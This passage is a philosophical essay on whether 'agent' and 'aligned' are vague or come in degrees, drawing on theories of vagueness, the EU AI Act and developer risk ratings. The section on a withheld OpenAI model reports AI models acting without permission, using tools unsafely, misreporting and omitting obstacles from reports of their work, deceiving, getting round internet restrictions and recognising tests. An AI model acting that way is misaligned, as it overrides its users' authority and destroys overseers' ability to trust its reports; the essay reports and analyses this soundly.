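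The rule also threatens the claim that borderline cases are unknowable. If an evaluator could tell that nothing settles whether the robot is an agent, she could apply the rule and conclude that it isn't one. An epistemicist has to answer that the evaluator can't tell this, because the use of the word "agent" may settle the question in a way too complicated for her to detect. The rule then guarantees that every statement is true or false, but it doesn't help anyone classify a particular system.

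Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, doesn't rely on the default. He suggests that a borderline statement can be true or false without anything making it so, and that this is why we can't discover which it is. It doesn't matter to his view how new the term "aligned" is, but it is hard to see what the truth of such a statement would consist in.

### Fearing a boundary that nobody can find

Suppose an engineer has just run step 18. If epistemicism is true, she may have destroyed the model's alignment. Can she sensibly fear that she has? The philosopher Hartry Field thinks that a rational man can't fear that he has just crossed the threshold into being old. Similarly, Nicholas Smith denies that we can even guess that the threshold for baldness is the 400th hair.

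We can fear, hope or guess something without evidence, but only if we understand it. If it makes no sense to have these attitudes about an exact threshold for old age, a simple explanation is that anyone who understands "old" knows that it has no such threshold. The same would be true of "aligned".

The epistemicist can answer by supposing that the engineer bets, separately for each version from 0 to 42, that it is not the last aligned one. She must lose one of these bets, since the model was aligned at the start and isn't at the end. A bookmaker could demand his money without being able to say which bet she had lost. So she ought to give at least one version some probability of being the last aligned one, and if she can do that, she can presumably worry that it is.

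This is less convincing than it looks, because a supervaluationist also accepts that exactly one bet loses, but denies that there is a hidden fact about which one. Stephen Schiffer denies that the usual laws of probability apply to vague statements. If a man is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that he is old and bald as that he is old. But our confidence should fall if we add the precise claim that he has an even number of hairs. Schiffer therefore needs rules for combining the two kinds of uncertainty, and people aren't always sure which kind they have.

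A simpler answer to Field is that the engineer has no reason to fear the boundary itself, even if it is real. Versions 17 and 18 will treat users almost the same way, and nobody will ever learn that one was aligned and the other was not. Her lack of fear therefore tells us little about whether the boundary exists. It makes more sense to fear an abrupt change like DeepSeek's. If her model could change that way, she could reasonably worry that she had trained it for one step too many, and she could test the latest version to find out.

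## Lines drawn by decision: a legal definition and a withheld model

An engineer can test a model thoroughly and still not know whether "aligned" applies to it. Courts and companies often can't leave such questions open, because they have to decide whether a law covers a machine or whether to release a model. The European Union had to draw a line when it defined "AI system" in law, and OpenAI drew one in September 2026 when it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a line may follow a word's existing meaning or give the word a new one.

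### The European Union's definition of an AI system

Apart from its rules on general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act covers only "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that, "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers, from the input it receives ...". The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but it doesn't have to.

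Autonomy comes in levels, but the definition requires only a minimum, which a recital (one of the Act's explanatory preliminaries) describes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this generously. They exclude machines that people operate entirely by hand, but include a program that needs someone to type in every input if it produces the output by itself. This line is fairly sharp because it is at the very bottom of the scale, but the Commission also writes of "some reasonable degree" of independence, and "reasonable" is vague.

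A digital thermostat meets the autonomy requirement. It presumably has an objective too, since the Commission counts goals that a developer has built into a system, and even goals that we can only deduce from its behaviour. But it fails the inference requirement, because the recital excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and "heat below the setting, stop above it" is such a rule, with or without a night schedule.

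The predictive controller is harder to classify, because everything depends on how it makes its forecast.

| How the controller forecasts the temperature | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A formula written by engineers | Outside the definition | People have defined all the rules |
| The average of last week's temperatures | Outside | The Commission gives almost the same example of a simple prediction |
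| An established physical model, with a few values estimated by machine learning | Probably outside | The Commission excludes similar physics-based systems |
| Machine learning from smart meters, weather forecasts and the household's habits | Inside | The Commission uses the same kinds of data in an example of AI that predicts energy consumption |

The legal definition divides machines by how people made them and doesn't mention anything like *k*, the weight of the forecast in our row of heating controllers. A controller that relies fully on an engineer's formula is outside the definition, while one that gives a tiny weight to a machine-learned forecast is arguably inside, though it behaves almost exactly like a machine with no forecast. The definition therefore doesn't pick out a point in the row, and two machines it classifies differently may heat a house identically.

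The legal definition also does not separate agents from non-agents. The Commission excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula, even though this program has a goal by the preference test for goal-directedness. A spam filter that has learned from labelled emails is an AI system, but it need not pass that test.

The definition itself has borderline cases. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, yet it excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that no exhaustive list is possible. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. When the Commission first published them, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised them in *AI system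 definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission plans to update them as new cases arise. Some vagueness may be tolerable here because, according to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to carry out long, difficult tasks with little human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's internal tests found that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when doing so was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved deceptively more often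 than its predecessor.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work. It had, however, become less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult. Mint explains that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

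The predecessor had met that bar less than a month earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra never did, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists other tests, including whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about coding work, and how it responds when its search tool is broken. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A model can therefore meet a company's bar while doing worse than an older model on another organisation's test.

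OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then it had also resumed training its most capable models, which it had paused after a different model got round the restrictions on its internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training restarted only after OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is a fault in communicating with users, which was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. Outsiders can't tell whether the new model still communicated better than GPT-6.1 or OpenAI accepted a lower standard, because Jain named no passing score in the reported remarks.

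OpenAI was deciding what to do with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it could have done so without any view on where "aligned" stops applying. Jain did not call the model misaligned, and OpenAI was not describing the existing meaning of "aligned" or giving the word a new one. A company can withhold an aligned model because criminals would misuse it, or release a model with doubtful goals because it is too weak to do harm.

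### Risk ratings

Developers also publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks, often using grades instead of a yes or no. Anthropic describes some risks from its models as "low" or "very low", and OpenAI classes dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's grades for its latest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, but only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement.

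Grades convey more than a yes or no, but they don't determine whether a model is released. OpenAI released both models despite the Critical grade, with added safeguards, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for behaviour that these grades don't measure. Someone also has to draw the lines between grades, such as where High begins, and "very low" and "low" are both vague unless the developer explains what separates them.

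The risk from a model depends on its goals, its abilities and how closely people monitor it. Better monitoring can lower the risk without changing the model's goals, so a model with "very low risk" is not necessarily "almost completely aligned".

### What a stipulated threshold does

A developer could give "aligned" an exact test. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, consider such a test for military systems. They define alignment as a matter of degree and regard deciding how much is enough as partly a value judgment. They suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints, such as an order not to attack a protected zone.

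Suppose "extensive" means 1,000 tests, and call a model "certified" if it violates no constraint in any of them. If the model has a probability *r* of a violation in each test, independently of the others, then

P(certified) = (1 − *r*)^1000

A model that breaks a constraint once in a thousand tests on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. With 5,000 tests, its chance would be less than 1 per cent. The choice of 1,000 therefore matters, although nothing in the meaning of "aligned" favours it over 5,000. A model that can recognise a test may also pass every one and still break the constraint in ordinary use. According to thezvi, OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

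For an epistemicist, "certified" is a new word with a known boundary, and introducing it leaves the unknown boundary of "aligned" where it was. The two boundaries are very unlikely to coincide. An evaluator can know that a model is certified without knowing whether it is aligned, and some certified models may not be aligned. But if nearly everyone began to use "aligned" to mean "certified", the boundary of "aligned" would eventually move to the threshold, because use helps to determine meaning.

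Supervaluationists can regard a threshold as the choice of one precisification for a particular purpose. The choice is arbitrary within limits, since it has to respect the clear cases. A test that certified a stone as aligned because it never violates any constraint would not make "aligned" more exact. We can avoid this by testing only agents, but then someone has to draw a line for "agent" too. The EU's definition may likewise fail to be a precisification of "artificial intelligence", because the Commission excludes a chess program that many people would call a clear case of AI. If so, it is better to say that the law has introduced a technical term. The term is only partly exact, since the Act defines it with existing words such as "infers".

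A degree theorist might call a model aligned when "it is aligned" is true to at least some chosen degree, say 0.9. This would be hard to apply because, as with the simulated mice, we have no way to choose between rival scales of truth. A threshold for something we can count, such as violations, avoids that problem. It doesn't measure how true it is that a model is aligned, and two models that barely differ can still fall on opposite sides of it. That is a drawback in a theory of the word "aligned", but a rule for releasing models has to treat some similar models differently.

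### Higher stakes

The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued in *Shifting Sands* (2000) that the boundaries of vague words move with our interests. On her view, something is expensive if it costs significantly more than normal, and what counts as significant depends on what we care about. Other philosophers usually group this view with contextualist theories, on which a vague word's boundary changes with the context.

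Fara used it to explain why we never find a boundary. When we compare two neighbours in a sorites series, their similarity matters to us, so the small difference between them isn't significant and they fall on the same side. The boundary is therefore never between the two we are comparing. This resembles Baumgaertner's moving categories, but here paying attention to the pair is enough to move the boundary.

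Suppose a model is "aligned" only if its goals don't depart significantly from what its principals want. The higher the stakes, the smaller the departure that counts as significant. Imagine a model that oversteps its instructions in one task out of 10,000. If it sorts holiday photographs, this hardly matters. If it handles a million bank transfers a day, it will overstep about a hundred times a day, and a bank would reasonably refuse to call it aligned.

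Jain's remark about a high bar for public release fits this view, but it doesn't show that the meaning of "aligned" changes. People demand more evidence and take fewer risks when a mistake would be serious, even if their words keep the same meaning. If nobody altered the model, it is much more natural to say that it was aligned *enough* for OpenAI's staff and not for the public than to say that it stopped being aligned on the day of its release. A contextualist can reply that we judge both periods by our present interests, so after the release we should say that the model was never aligned. But then the evaluator who called it aligned the day before was also right, by her interests at the time.

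Another problem is whose interests count. A company with a launch date and a customer with savings to protect care about different things. If the meaning of "aligned" depends on the speaker's interests, the company can truly say that a model is aligned while the customer truly says that it is not. They would seem to disagree without contradicting each other. If both accept a threshold before anyone tests the model, they can at least disagree about whether the model meets it.

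### Choosing when nothing settles the matter

A developer may have to act on a borderline case before anyone has agreed on a threshold. Suppose it has signed a contract to supply only aligned models. It knows exactly how its new model will behave, but the model is a borderline case of "aligned". The figures below give the value of each choice to the developer, including the loss from breaking the contract.

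| | If the model counts as aligned | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the model | 10 | −30 |
| Supply a limited version | 4 | −5 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |

An epistemicist can treat this as ordinary uncertainty about a hidden fact. If the developer is 70 per cent confident that the model is aligned, supplying it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2. The limited version has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5, or 1.3. Withholding has a value of 0, so the developer should supply the limited version.

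If there is no hidden fact, it is less clear what the 70 per cent confidence would be about. Williams, who criticised Smith's degree theory, argued in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) that a rational person settles an indeterminate question arbitrarily, acts on that answer, and sticks to it in later choices. On this account, the developer may count the model as aligned and supply it, or count it as not aligned and withhold it. It may not supply the limited version, because that is not the best choice under either answer.

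This result is surprising, since the limited version looks like a sensible compromise. One defence of the result is that we normally hedge against bad luck, and if nothing is hidden, no luck is involved. But the customer may sue, and then a judge will have to decide whether the model was aligned. The developer doesn't know how the judge will rule, so there is ordinary uncertainty and hedging makes sense again.

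The account also applies to a limited set of decisions, because the vagueness of "aligned" matters only when something of value depends on the word itself, as it does when a contract or a law uses it. If a model is going to delete a customer's files, the loss will be the same whatever we call the model. OpenAI was mostly asking how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave in millions of future tasks. The answer was unknown, but there is no reason to think it was indeterminate.

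### Vagueness and the values of stakeholders

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, by Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, considers such decisions from the perspective of the people they affect. Dobbe and his co-authors argue that developers can't use mathematics alone to remove vagueness about what makes a system safe. They pair each of three views of vagueness with an attitude to values and a kind of feedback that developers might seek.

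| View of vagueness | Attitude to values | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One option is always better, worse or equal, even if we don't know which | Preference learning: inferring what people want from what they choose |
| Ontic incomparabilism: the world itself leaves the boundary open | No single scheme can rank all human values | Refusal: rejecting a system as unsuitable |
| Semantic indeterminism: a word is only as definite as a community's agreement about it | The lines between ways of talking are fuzzy | Equitable outcomes: measuring and correcting unfair differences between groups |

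They regard each kind of feedback as incomplete. Preference learning fails where developers can't or shouldn't observe people's choices. Refusing a technology, as critics do when they compare facial recognition to plutonium, leaves open what to build instead. Fairness measures postpone the dispute about what fairness is. Their example of this postponement is the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which left exact technical solutions to later standards or to the provider. They want developers to combine all three kinds of feedback and to make room for dissent.

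The matches are looser than the table suggests. To illustrate semantic indeterminism, the paper imagines Persians, Romans and Greek cities that each confidently use a different cut-off for "heap". This disagreement between communities is closer to ambiguity than to what supervaluationists mean by vagueness, which persists even within a single community. An epistemicist can also refuse a system, and a supervaluationist can learn people's preferences. OpenAI's decision looks a little like refusal, but the company rejected one version of its product for not meeting a standard and released another seven weeks later.

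Their idea of a hard choice, taken from the philosopher Ruth Chang, fits that decision better. Two options are on a par if they are comparable in importance but neither is better and they aren't equal. A slight gain in persistence would settle the choice between two models if persistence and staying within scope were exactly equal in value, but it may not if they are on a par. Dobbe and his co-authors extend Chang's idea from one person choosing to groups whose members want different things and have unequal power, which makes such choices political.

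Their account of epistemicism contains a mistake. They write that if every property has a sharp boundary, more information may help to reveal "where the boundary actually is or could be drawn". The first half doesn't follow, since a fact can exist without being discoverable. Williamson denies it outright, because his margin-for-error argument applies even to an evaluator who knows everything about the model. The first half does hold for relative borderline cases. The second half is true, since a company that knows how often a model oversteps its instructions can better choose a threshold, but this is different from discovering one.

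This weakens the link between epistemicism and preference learning. A heating controller that records how a family sets the dial for a year may learn that they like the bedroom at 17 degrees. It may even learn the temperature at which each of them starts to call the room warm, and that they differ by a degree or two. If Williamson is right, none of this would reveal the exact temperature at which "warm" becomes true of the room.

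## Whether alignment comes in degrees or only has a blurred boundary

"Warm" has a blurred boundary, and one room can also be warmer than another. So many words combine these two features that it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. Someone who has followed the row of heating controllers might conclude that alignment comes in degrees, because no single small step seems to turn a machine that isn't aligned into one that is. That conclusion could mean any of three things:

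- "Aligned" is gradable, so one system can be more aligned than another.
- "Aligned" is vague, so it has borderline cases and no evident sharp boundary.
- Statements that a system is aligned have degrees of truth, so "it is aligned" can be partly true.

A word can be gradable without being vague, or the reverse. Whether sentences that use a vague word can be true to a degree depends on which theory of vagueness is right.

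### Scales and blurred boundaries

"Over two metres tall" depends on height, which comes in degrees, but it has an exact boundary. It applies to a man of 2.001 metres but not to one of 1.999 metres. The phrase isn't gradable, since nobody is more over two metres tall than anyone else. "Taller than Lee" is both gradable and exact. Kim may be slightly or much taller than Lee, but any extra height makes her taller.

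The word "vehicle" has a blurred boundary, since it is unclear whether a pair of roller skates is a vehicle, but we don't ordinarily say that one thing is "more vehicle" than another. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) mentions a similar suggestion that a series of cases could run from clear killing to clear letting die, with borderline cases in between, even though killing doesn't come in degrees.

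| Expression | Gradable? | Vague? |
|---|---|---|
| Over two metres tall | No, though it rests on a scale | No |
| Taller than Lee | Yes | No |
| Vehicle | No | Yes |
| Tall | Yes | Yes |

We can call one machine "more of an agent" than another, just as we can call a bicycle more of a vehicle than a pair of roller skates, but both phrases seem to mean only that one thing is closer to the clear cases. Dougherty also describes a kind of vagueness that needs no scale. If moral responsibility consists of rationality, self-governance and a capacity to act on moral considerations, then someone with all three is clearly a responsible agent, and someone with only two may be a borderline case. If agency is a cluster of capacities, as Chai and Railton's list of seven suggests, "agent" could be vague in the same way.

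The fact that a word is gradable and vague does not settle whether truth comes in degrees. "Tall" is both, but an epistemicist thinks that every statement that someone is tall is simply true or false. Diana Raffman also avoids degrees of truth, but without positing a hidden boundary. On her "multiple range" theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a word is vague because speakers may stop applying it at any of several places, even within a single context. Going down from age 60 to 20, a competent speaker may stop calling a ballerina old at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half. "A ballerina of 32 is old" is true relative to the ranges that include 32 and false relative to the others, but never partly true.

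### What small steps can show

Neighboring cases in a sorites series differ slightly in whatever determines whether the word applies, but not necessarily in the property the word stands for. We could build a series for "vehicle" by taking a car apart one screw at a time until only a pile of metal remained. The number of screws falls gradually, but it doesn't follow that each removal makes the car less of a vehicle, since it may be just as much a vehicle after losing the first hundred.

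A series of small steps doesn't show that a term is vague. A row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, can run from men who are not over two metres tall to men who are, yet "over two metres tall" has a sharp boundary. Such a series is a sign of vagueness only if we also can't find any step at which the term starts to apply.

Each heating controller in the row differed from the last in something like the weight given to a forecast or the size of a spending limit. No step looked like the point where agency begins, so the row is good evidence that "agent" is vague. But it is not evidence that each machine has slightly more agency than the last, or that "it is an agent" becomes slightly truer at every step.

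### An argument about free will

In *"Free Will" is Vague*, the philosopher Santiago Amaya argues that free will comes in degrees because the conditions for acting freely do. If freedom requires the ability to do otherwise, someone with compulsive urges has less of that ability than someone with good self-control. If freedom requires a capacity to respond to moral reasons, some people would respond to them in more possible situations than others. This argument could serve as a model for one about "aligned".

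The second step is that no sharp boundary separates free actions from the rest. Some conditions for free action can be measured exactly, but no point on the scale seems the right place for a boundary. For example, many philosophers think that earlier causes must not completely determine a free decision, and we could measure how probable those causes made the decision. But John Fischer objects that our status as agents shouldn't "hang on a thread", such as the difference between a probability of 0.99 and one of 1. Other conditions, such as responding to moral reasons well enough, are closer to what matters but have no exact measure.

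Amaya considers an objection to the first step. A college may judge applicants by standards they meet to different degrees, but none of the successful ones is "more accepted" than the others. He replies that a word can be vague without being graded. All adults may be equally adult, yet it is unclear exactly when a child becomes one. So his conclusion that "free" is vague doesn't depend on free will coming in degrees, which the objection leaves in doubt.

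How reliably a system pursues goals and how closely those goals match what people want both come in degrees, but the word "aligned" could still be non-gradable, like "accepted". To find out, we have to look at how people use it.

Amaya's second step applies well to agency. MEG gives a simulated mouse an exact score, but no particular score seems to mark where agency begins. "Having goals" is closer to what we care about and has no agreed measure. The match between goals and wishes is different because its scale has one special point, a perfect match. But a probability of exactly 1 is special too, and Fischer still doesn't want responsibility to depend on it. It would be similarly odd for an otherwise perfect model to fail to be aligned because it valued green tea slightly too highly.

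Amaya also warns that an argument with only a few cases can be a sorites in disguise. His example starts with a man whose brain is under scientists' control and ends with a man who has an ordinary history in a deterministic world. If the first man is not free and no case differs significantly from the next, it seems that the last man is not free either. An opponent can start with the last man, assume he is free, and conclude that both are. Similarly, someone might argue that an autonomous agent has no goals because autocomplete has none, a chatbot is only a better autocomplete, and an agent is only a chatbot with tools. Each comparison may be fair even if the conclusion is false.

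### Maximum, minimum and relative standards

Van Rooij explains in *Vagueness and linguistics* that philosophers who write about vagueness mostly discuss tolerance, whereas linguists mostly discuss gradable adjectives. Linguists have found that these adjectives don't all work like "tall". In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), Kennedy and McNally distinguish three kinds of standard that a thing may have to meet for such an adjective to apply to it.

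| Standard | Examples | When the word applies | With "half" or "partially" | In a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Tall, long, expensive | The thing exceeds a norm for things of its kind | Odd: "half long" | If A is longer than B, both may be short |
| Minimum | Wet, open, bent | The thing has the property to some degree above zero | A partially wet table is wet | If A is wetter than B, A is wet |
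| Maximum | Dry, full, straight | The thing has the highest possible degree | A partially full glass isn't full | If A is drier than B, B isn't dry |

A relative standard changes with the comparison group, as the standard for "tall" does between jockeys and basketball players. A maximum or minimum standard stays the same because an end of the scale fixes it.

We can first try these tests on "aligned" as it applies to car wheels. "Fully aligned" sounds natural, unlike "fully tall". Partially aligned wheels are not yet aligned, and if the front wheels are more aligned than the back ones, the back ones are not aligned. "Aligned" therefore seems to have a maximum standard here, like "straight". This fits Kennedy and McNally's view that an adjective formed from a verb usually takes its scale from the process the verb describes. Loading a truck has a beginning and an end, so a truck can be half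 loaded or fully loaded, and the same is true of aligning wheels.

"Misaligned", like "bent", has a minimum standard, so slightly misaligned wheels are misaligned, and if one pair is more misaligned than another, the first pair is misaligned. Kennedy and McNally point out that when a word has a minimum standard and its opposite has a maximum standard, denying one implies the other, so a door that isn't open is closed. Likewise, wheels that aren't misaligned are aligned. This may be partly why "aligned or misaligned" sounds like a truism. But the pattern holds only for things that can be aligned or misaligned, which excludes things like stones.

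The evidence for AI systems is mixed. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained to satisfy average preferences may be "well-aligned to no one in particular". Kennedy and McNally argue that "well" combines with adjectives whose scale has both a top and a bottom, whereas "very" needs an adjective with a relative standard. In about 100 million words of English, "well acquainted" occurred 56 times and "very acquainted" never, while "very surprised" occurred 151 times and "well surprised" never. So "well-aligned" suggests a scale that ends in perfect alignment.

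However, Browne and Bailey can't be requiring systems to be provably perfect to pass their test, since they say that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible. Also, if the standard were a maximum, it should sound contradictory to say that two chatbots are both aligned but one is more aligned than the other, and it doesn't.

The standard for "dry" also depends on what it describes. If the glasses are drier than the plates, the plates aren't dry, but one region can be drier than another when both are dry. "Aligned" may likewise have a maximum standard for wheels and often a relative one for AI models. Kennedy and McNally say that when a word's scale has endpoints, its standard is normally one of them, but they allow exceptions.

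### Aligned, loosely speaking

Another possible explanation for why people call imperfect models aligned is that "aligned" always has a maximum standard and they are speaking loosely. We can call a theatre empty when a handful of people have turned up. Kennedy and McNally suggest that such a statement is strictly false but close enough to the truth to be useful, and that the context determines how close it must be. Someone can still insist on the strict meaning, for example by pointing out that a glass described as empty has a few drops left.

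On this view, hardly any system that people call aligned is strictly aligned, and a developer could even call a model "well aligned" without implying that it is aligned. Kennedy and McNally give a similar example, in which a foreman says that the hay is well loaded so far while his men are still loading the truck. He can say this even though the hay is not yet loaded.

A maximum standard would also change the sorites argument. Suppose there is a row of clear agents in which the first has exactly the wanted goals and each of the others departs from them by a thousandth more than the one before. If "aligned" requires a perfect match, the first agent is aligned and the second isn't. The tolerance principle then fails at a known point, the first step, so there is no hidden boundary and no need for degrees of truth.

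This solution is less useful than it looks. An evaluator who accepts it still has to decide whether a model is close enough to perfect to call aligned, and "close enough" is as vague as "tall". The strict meaning has a sharp boundary, but almost nobody needs to know which side of it a model is on. The solution also doesn't help with the delivery robot, where the only doubt is whether the robot is an agent.

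### "More aligned than"

All three theories of vagueness can explain sentences of the form "A is more aligned than B". The simplest explanation uses a scale. Let *m*(*x*) stand for how closely the goals of *x* match its principals' wishes, and let *s* be the standard that a system has to exceed:

- "A is more aligned than B" is true if *m*(A) > *m*(B).
- "A is aligned" is true if A is an agent and *m*(A) > *s*.

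Kennedy and McNally analyse "expensive" and "tall" in much the same way. An epistemicist can add that *s* has an exact value that nobody can know. The comparison doesn't involve *s*, so we may know that A is more aligned than B without knowing whether either is aligned.

Supervaluationists can explain the comparison with an idea from Hans Kamp and David Lewis. A is more aligned than B if A counts as aligned on every precisification (every acceptable way of making "aligned" precise) on which B does, and on some others as well. A degree theorist can say instead that "A is aligned" is truer than "B is aligned". On Nicholas Smith's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, if John is balder than Jo, then "John is bald" has a higher degree of truth than "Jo is bald".

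Both explanations have trouble with clear cases. A man of 2.2 metres is taller than a man of 2.1 metres, but both are tall on every permissible precisification, and "he is tall" is completely true of both. Supervaluationists can respond by also considering unreasonable ways of drawing the line, such as counting only people over 2.15 metres as tall. Degree theorists can refuse to call "he is tall" completely true of anyone who could be taller, but then hardly anything we say with a gradable word is completely true.

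"Aligned" creates a further difficulty that "tall" doesn't. Suppose a company's old delivery robot gets stuck at some obstacles, while its new one gets round all of them and replans when a road is closed. Both head for the address the owner enters, so their goals, so far as they have any, match her wishes equally well. The new robot is more capable and more of an agent, but it would be strange to call it more *aligned*.

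Yet the last two explanations imply that the new robot is more aligned. For a supervaluationist, it counts as an agent on more precisifications, so it also counts as aligned on more of them. For a degree theorist, if "it is an agent" is truer of the new robot, so is "it is aligned". To avoid this result, a supervaluationist can keep the boundary of "agent" fixed and vary only how closely the goals must match. A degree theorist can compare only how true it is that the goals match. Either way, "more aligned" then compares only goals, as it does on the simple scale.

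Like the improvement from the old robot to the new one, the steps from thermostat to autonomous agent increase agency while the match between the machine's goals and its principals' wishes stays the same. They are a reason to think that "aligned" inherits a blurred boundary from "agent", but not that the machines gradually become more aligned. Alignment does seem to come in degrees, but to illustrate that we would need a series of systems that are all clearly agents and whose goals come closer and closer to what their principals want.

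### Several values and one score

The function *m* assumes that we can put every agent's goals on a single scale. Bao and colleagues object to scores of this kind. A common way to train a language model combines separate ratings into one reward:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + ... + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Each *r* is a rating for one value, such as helpfulness or safety, and each *w* is the weight of that value. Because the formula only adds, a high rating on one value can make up for a serious failure on another. Suppose that three values have equal weight and we rate two models from 0 to 1:

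| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Models A and B have the same average, but a hospital might refuse to use model A. Bao and colleagues picture alignment as a region with a separate threshold for each of the three values. If every threshold is 0.6, model B is inside the region, but model A's low safety rating puts it outside, however helpful it is.

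Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 artificial prompts in which values conflicted, legitimate groups disagreed or important information was missing. For example, a cybersecurity expert might ask for code to analyse a weakness, and a good response might be to ask whether she has authorisation. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and dealt with it properly, and 27.2 per cent did so at least partly. Because the prompts were designed to be difficult in these ways, the figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Bao and colleagues present the test as showing that a response can look acceptable by the usual standards of helpfulness and safety while ignoring the conflict.

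"More aligned" still has a meaning despite the objection. If one model is at least as good as another on every value and better on one, it is more aligned however we weigh the values. When each model is better on some value, the comparison depends on the weights. The Kamp and Lewis approach can represent this, because a precisification can include a choice of weights. If A ranks higher on some choices and B on others, neither is more aligned than the other on all of them. As with agency, a theory that gives each model a single degree of truth has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

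"More aligned" can also leave open what we are measuring. Kennedy and McNally note that a "much admired" statesman may have many admirers or a few passionate ones. Similarly, one model might be more aligned than another because its goals match more closely, because they match in more situations, or because they suit more of the people it serves. A speaker can remove this ambiguity by saying which she means, but it would still be unclear how close a match has to be.

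### How people judge borderline cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several studies of how ordinary speakers use vague words, including work by Alxatib and Pelletier, Ripley, Serchuk and colleagues, and Raffman. Some experiments suggest that people say "both" about as readily as "neither" when a case is borderline.

This is awkward for any theory that keeps classical logic. Let *T* stand for "he is tall":

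- "He is both tall and not tall" is *T* ∧ ¬*T*.
- "He is neither tall nor not tall" is ¬*T* ∧ ¬¬*T*.

In classical logic ¬¬*T* is equivalent to *T*, so the two sentences are equivalent and both are contradictions. Epistemicists count them as false, supervaluationists count them as superfalse, and Edgington's theory gives them a verity of 0. Subvaluationists accept "he is tall" and "he is not tall" separately, but not their conjunction, because no precisification makes both true. Only the usual degree theory makes both sentences half true of a man who is tall to degree 0.5, so it best explains why people might accept them equally often.

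But, as with mouse 50, "he is tall or not tall" is then also only half true. This is a problem for the theory if people accept that sentence much more readily than the two contradictions.

Defenders of classical logic can reply that people don't mean these sentences literally. "Neither" may mean that he is not clearly tall and not clearly not tall, which every theory allows. "Both" may mean that he is tall by one standard and not by another. On Raffman's theory, someone who says "both" could be reporting that either description is permissible. An experimenter would have to ask people what they meant, because counting their answers doesn't show whether they believe a contradiction or are speaking in shorthand.

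Differences between speakers are also hard to interpret, because they fit rival theories of vagueness. If people going along the same row stop saying "tall" at different places, Raffman holds that none of them need be mistaken, while an epistemicist holds that nearly all of them have misplaced the boundary.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on "agent" or "aligned", and results for "tall" would not transfer directly. "Neither aligned nor misaligned" isn't a contradiction, since it is true of a stone. Researchers would also have to ask about "neither aligned nor not aligned", the counterpart of "neither tall nor not tall".

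The same study could also test the claim about the two delivery robots. One group of people would compare simulated mice that differ only in how reliably they go to the cheese their owner wants them to get. Another group would compare perfectly reliable mice that head for places at different distances from the cheese. Both groups would say which mouse is more of an agent and which is more aligned. If the first group called the more reliable mouse more aligned, it would be wrong to say that "more aligned" compares only goals.
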